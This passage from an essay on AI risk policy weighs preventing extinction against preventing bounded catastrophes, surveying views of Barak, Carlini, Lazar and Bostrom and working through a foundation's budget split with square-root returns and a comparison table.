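Restricting public access to a model that is good at hacking keeps it from criminals, but also from small utilities that need to find their own weaknesses. In cybersecurity, Barak would put at least as much effort into helping defenders as into blocking attackers. For biological weapons, where the balance between attack and defence is less clear, Barak sees restrictions as a way to allow time for better defences. Another option is to let people use a model but monitor it for misuse, since a spy has more to lose from being caught than from being refused. But monitoring reduces privacy, which helps protect people against authoritarian governments. Barak's compromise is to have AI do the monitoring under strict rules about what it may report.

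Kasirzadeh suggests that strong central authorities may be best at preventing a sudden takeover, while local bodies may be better at noticing gradual damage. But central authorities could themselves become dangerous. Extreme concentration of power is one of Bales's routes to existential catastrophe, so the trade-off is partly between two existential risks. In 2023, Lazar and colleagues warned that the regulations AI executives were proposing would further entrench those executives' power.

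The response to a bounded catastrophe could even help cause an existential one. Barak guesses that if AI goes very badly, it will be through a combination of causes, a "hot mess". In one example, AI takes many jobs and the public turns against it. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the American government panics and reserves all new models for AI companies' own research and national security. China starts a secret programme of its own. Each side fears the other's hidden progress, until one thinks it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

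### Dividing a budget

Suppose a foundation has $100 million to divide between preventing extinction and preventing bounded catastrophes. It thinks money does three times as much good in the first area, but that each extra dollar in either area achieves less than the one before. One way to express this is to let the benefit grow with the square root of spending:

total benefit = 3√x + √y

Here x is the spending on extinction risk and y the spending on bounded catastrophes, both in millions of dollars. Under the best split, the last dollar is equally useful in both areas, so 3/(2√x) = 1/(2√y). This gives x = 9y, or $90 million for extinction risk and $10 million for bounded catastrophes. The ratio of spending is the square of the ratio of the weights.

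Spending everything on extinction risk would give a benefit of 30. The best split gives 31.6, only 5% more, and an equal split gives 28.3. The foundation would therefore do better by ignoring bounded catastrophes than by dividing its money equally. But moving the first $1 million to bounded catastrophes does over six times as much good as leaving it with extinction risk.

Other assumptions give very different results.

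| Assumption | Extinction | Bounded catastrophes | Measures that help with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit grows with the square root of spending | 90% | 10% | Not available |
| Benefit grows with the logarithm of spending | 75% | 25% | Not available |
| Benefit grows with spending to the power 0.8 | 99.6% | 0.4% | Not available |
| Square root, but others already spend $20 million on bounded catastrophes | 100% | 0% | Not available |
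| Square root, with a shared measure half as effective as specialised work on each danger | 64% | 7% | 29% |

The split of resources between the two kinds of work depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish, which nobody has measured for either. If returns diminish more slowly, almost all the resources go to the area with the larger weight.

The weights compare what money achieves. If the foundation based the weights on expected losses instead, using a 0.1% chance of extinction and the $110 billion disaster from the earlier comparison, the ratio would be more than 7,000 to 1, and bounded catastrophes would get about $2 of the $100 million.

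In the last row of the table, a shared measure, such as more secure software, has an assumed weight of 2, the average of 3 and 1. The measure raises the total benefit by 18%, even though it is less effective against extinction than specialised work. A funder who cares mostly about extinction would therefore have good reason to pay for it.

Skilled people can be harder to divide between the two kinds of risk than money. Few researchers know how to test whether a frontier model can break into a network, and fewer still also understand power equipment. If one of them spends a month on substation controllers, they cannot spend it finding out whether models hide their goals. But most grid engineers could not easily move to alignment research, so employing more of them takes little away from that research.

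### The view that only extinction matters at the margin

Some people would spend the whole budget on preventing extinction. One reason is Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome with no existential catastrophe. Under this rule, a blackout or a pandemic matters only if it changes that probability. Bostrom presents maxipok as a rule of thumb. It would be hard to accept as an absolute rule, because a pandemic that killed 50 million people would count for nothing if humanity's long-term prospects stayed the same.

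A better reason is that others already pay to prevent bounded catastrophes. In the example, the foundation should spend all its money on preventing extinction once others spend more than about $11 million on preventing bounded catastrophes. Banks and governments spend far more than that on cybersecurity alone. Someone who cares a great deal about blackouts can therefore still think the next dollar of AI safety money should go to preventing extinction.

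Time may point the same way. If superintelligence comes within two years, a large transformer ordered today might arrive too late to matter.

None of this justifies ignoring every project on bounded catastrophes. Even large budgets leave gaps, such as default passwords at small utilities. The argument from time also depends on high confidence that superintelligence will arrive soon. If it takes 15 years, the electrical transformer may be useful for most of that period.

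### Proposals for cooperation

Carlini wants people who disagree about AI's future to start by agreeing that things could go very badly if AI becomes highly capable. Someone who doubts that AI will ever become highly capable can still accept this, because the statement is conditional. People worried about job losses or biased decisions would be extending concerns they already have, and those worried about extinction would gain a public more willing to listen.

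Carlini, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, would start with nearer dangers even for the sake of preventing extinction. He thinks extinction is less likely than the other harms and would come after them. He also argues that people can imagine losing a job more easily than human extinction, and that rules made for smaller harms could later extend to larger ones. Some rules could, such as a duty to report incidents or to let outsiders test a model, but reimbursing fraud victims would not help control a superintelligence.

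In 2023, Lazar and colleagues called for institutions that would reduce existing risks and also be ready for new ones. They accepted that extreme risks belonged in the discussion as long as they didn't dominate it. They asked why anyone would trust a society that would not deal with the harms of existing AI to handle future AI. They also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere supported building vastly more powerful systems, a question that people worried about extinction have reason to ask too.

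The two proposals could support many of the same rules, but they differ from the extinction-first view on what to do first. Carlini admits that his plan fails if AI goes from generally capable to superhuman within days or weeks, because people would have no time to learn from the smaller disasters. He adds that it could also fail if progress is slow, because people might get used to each new harm while courts and legislators are still arguing about the last one.
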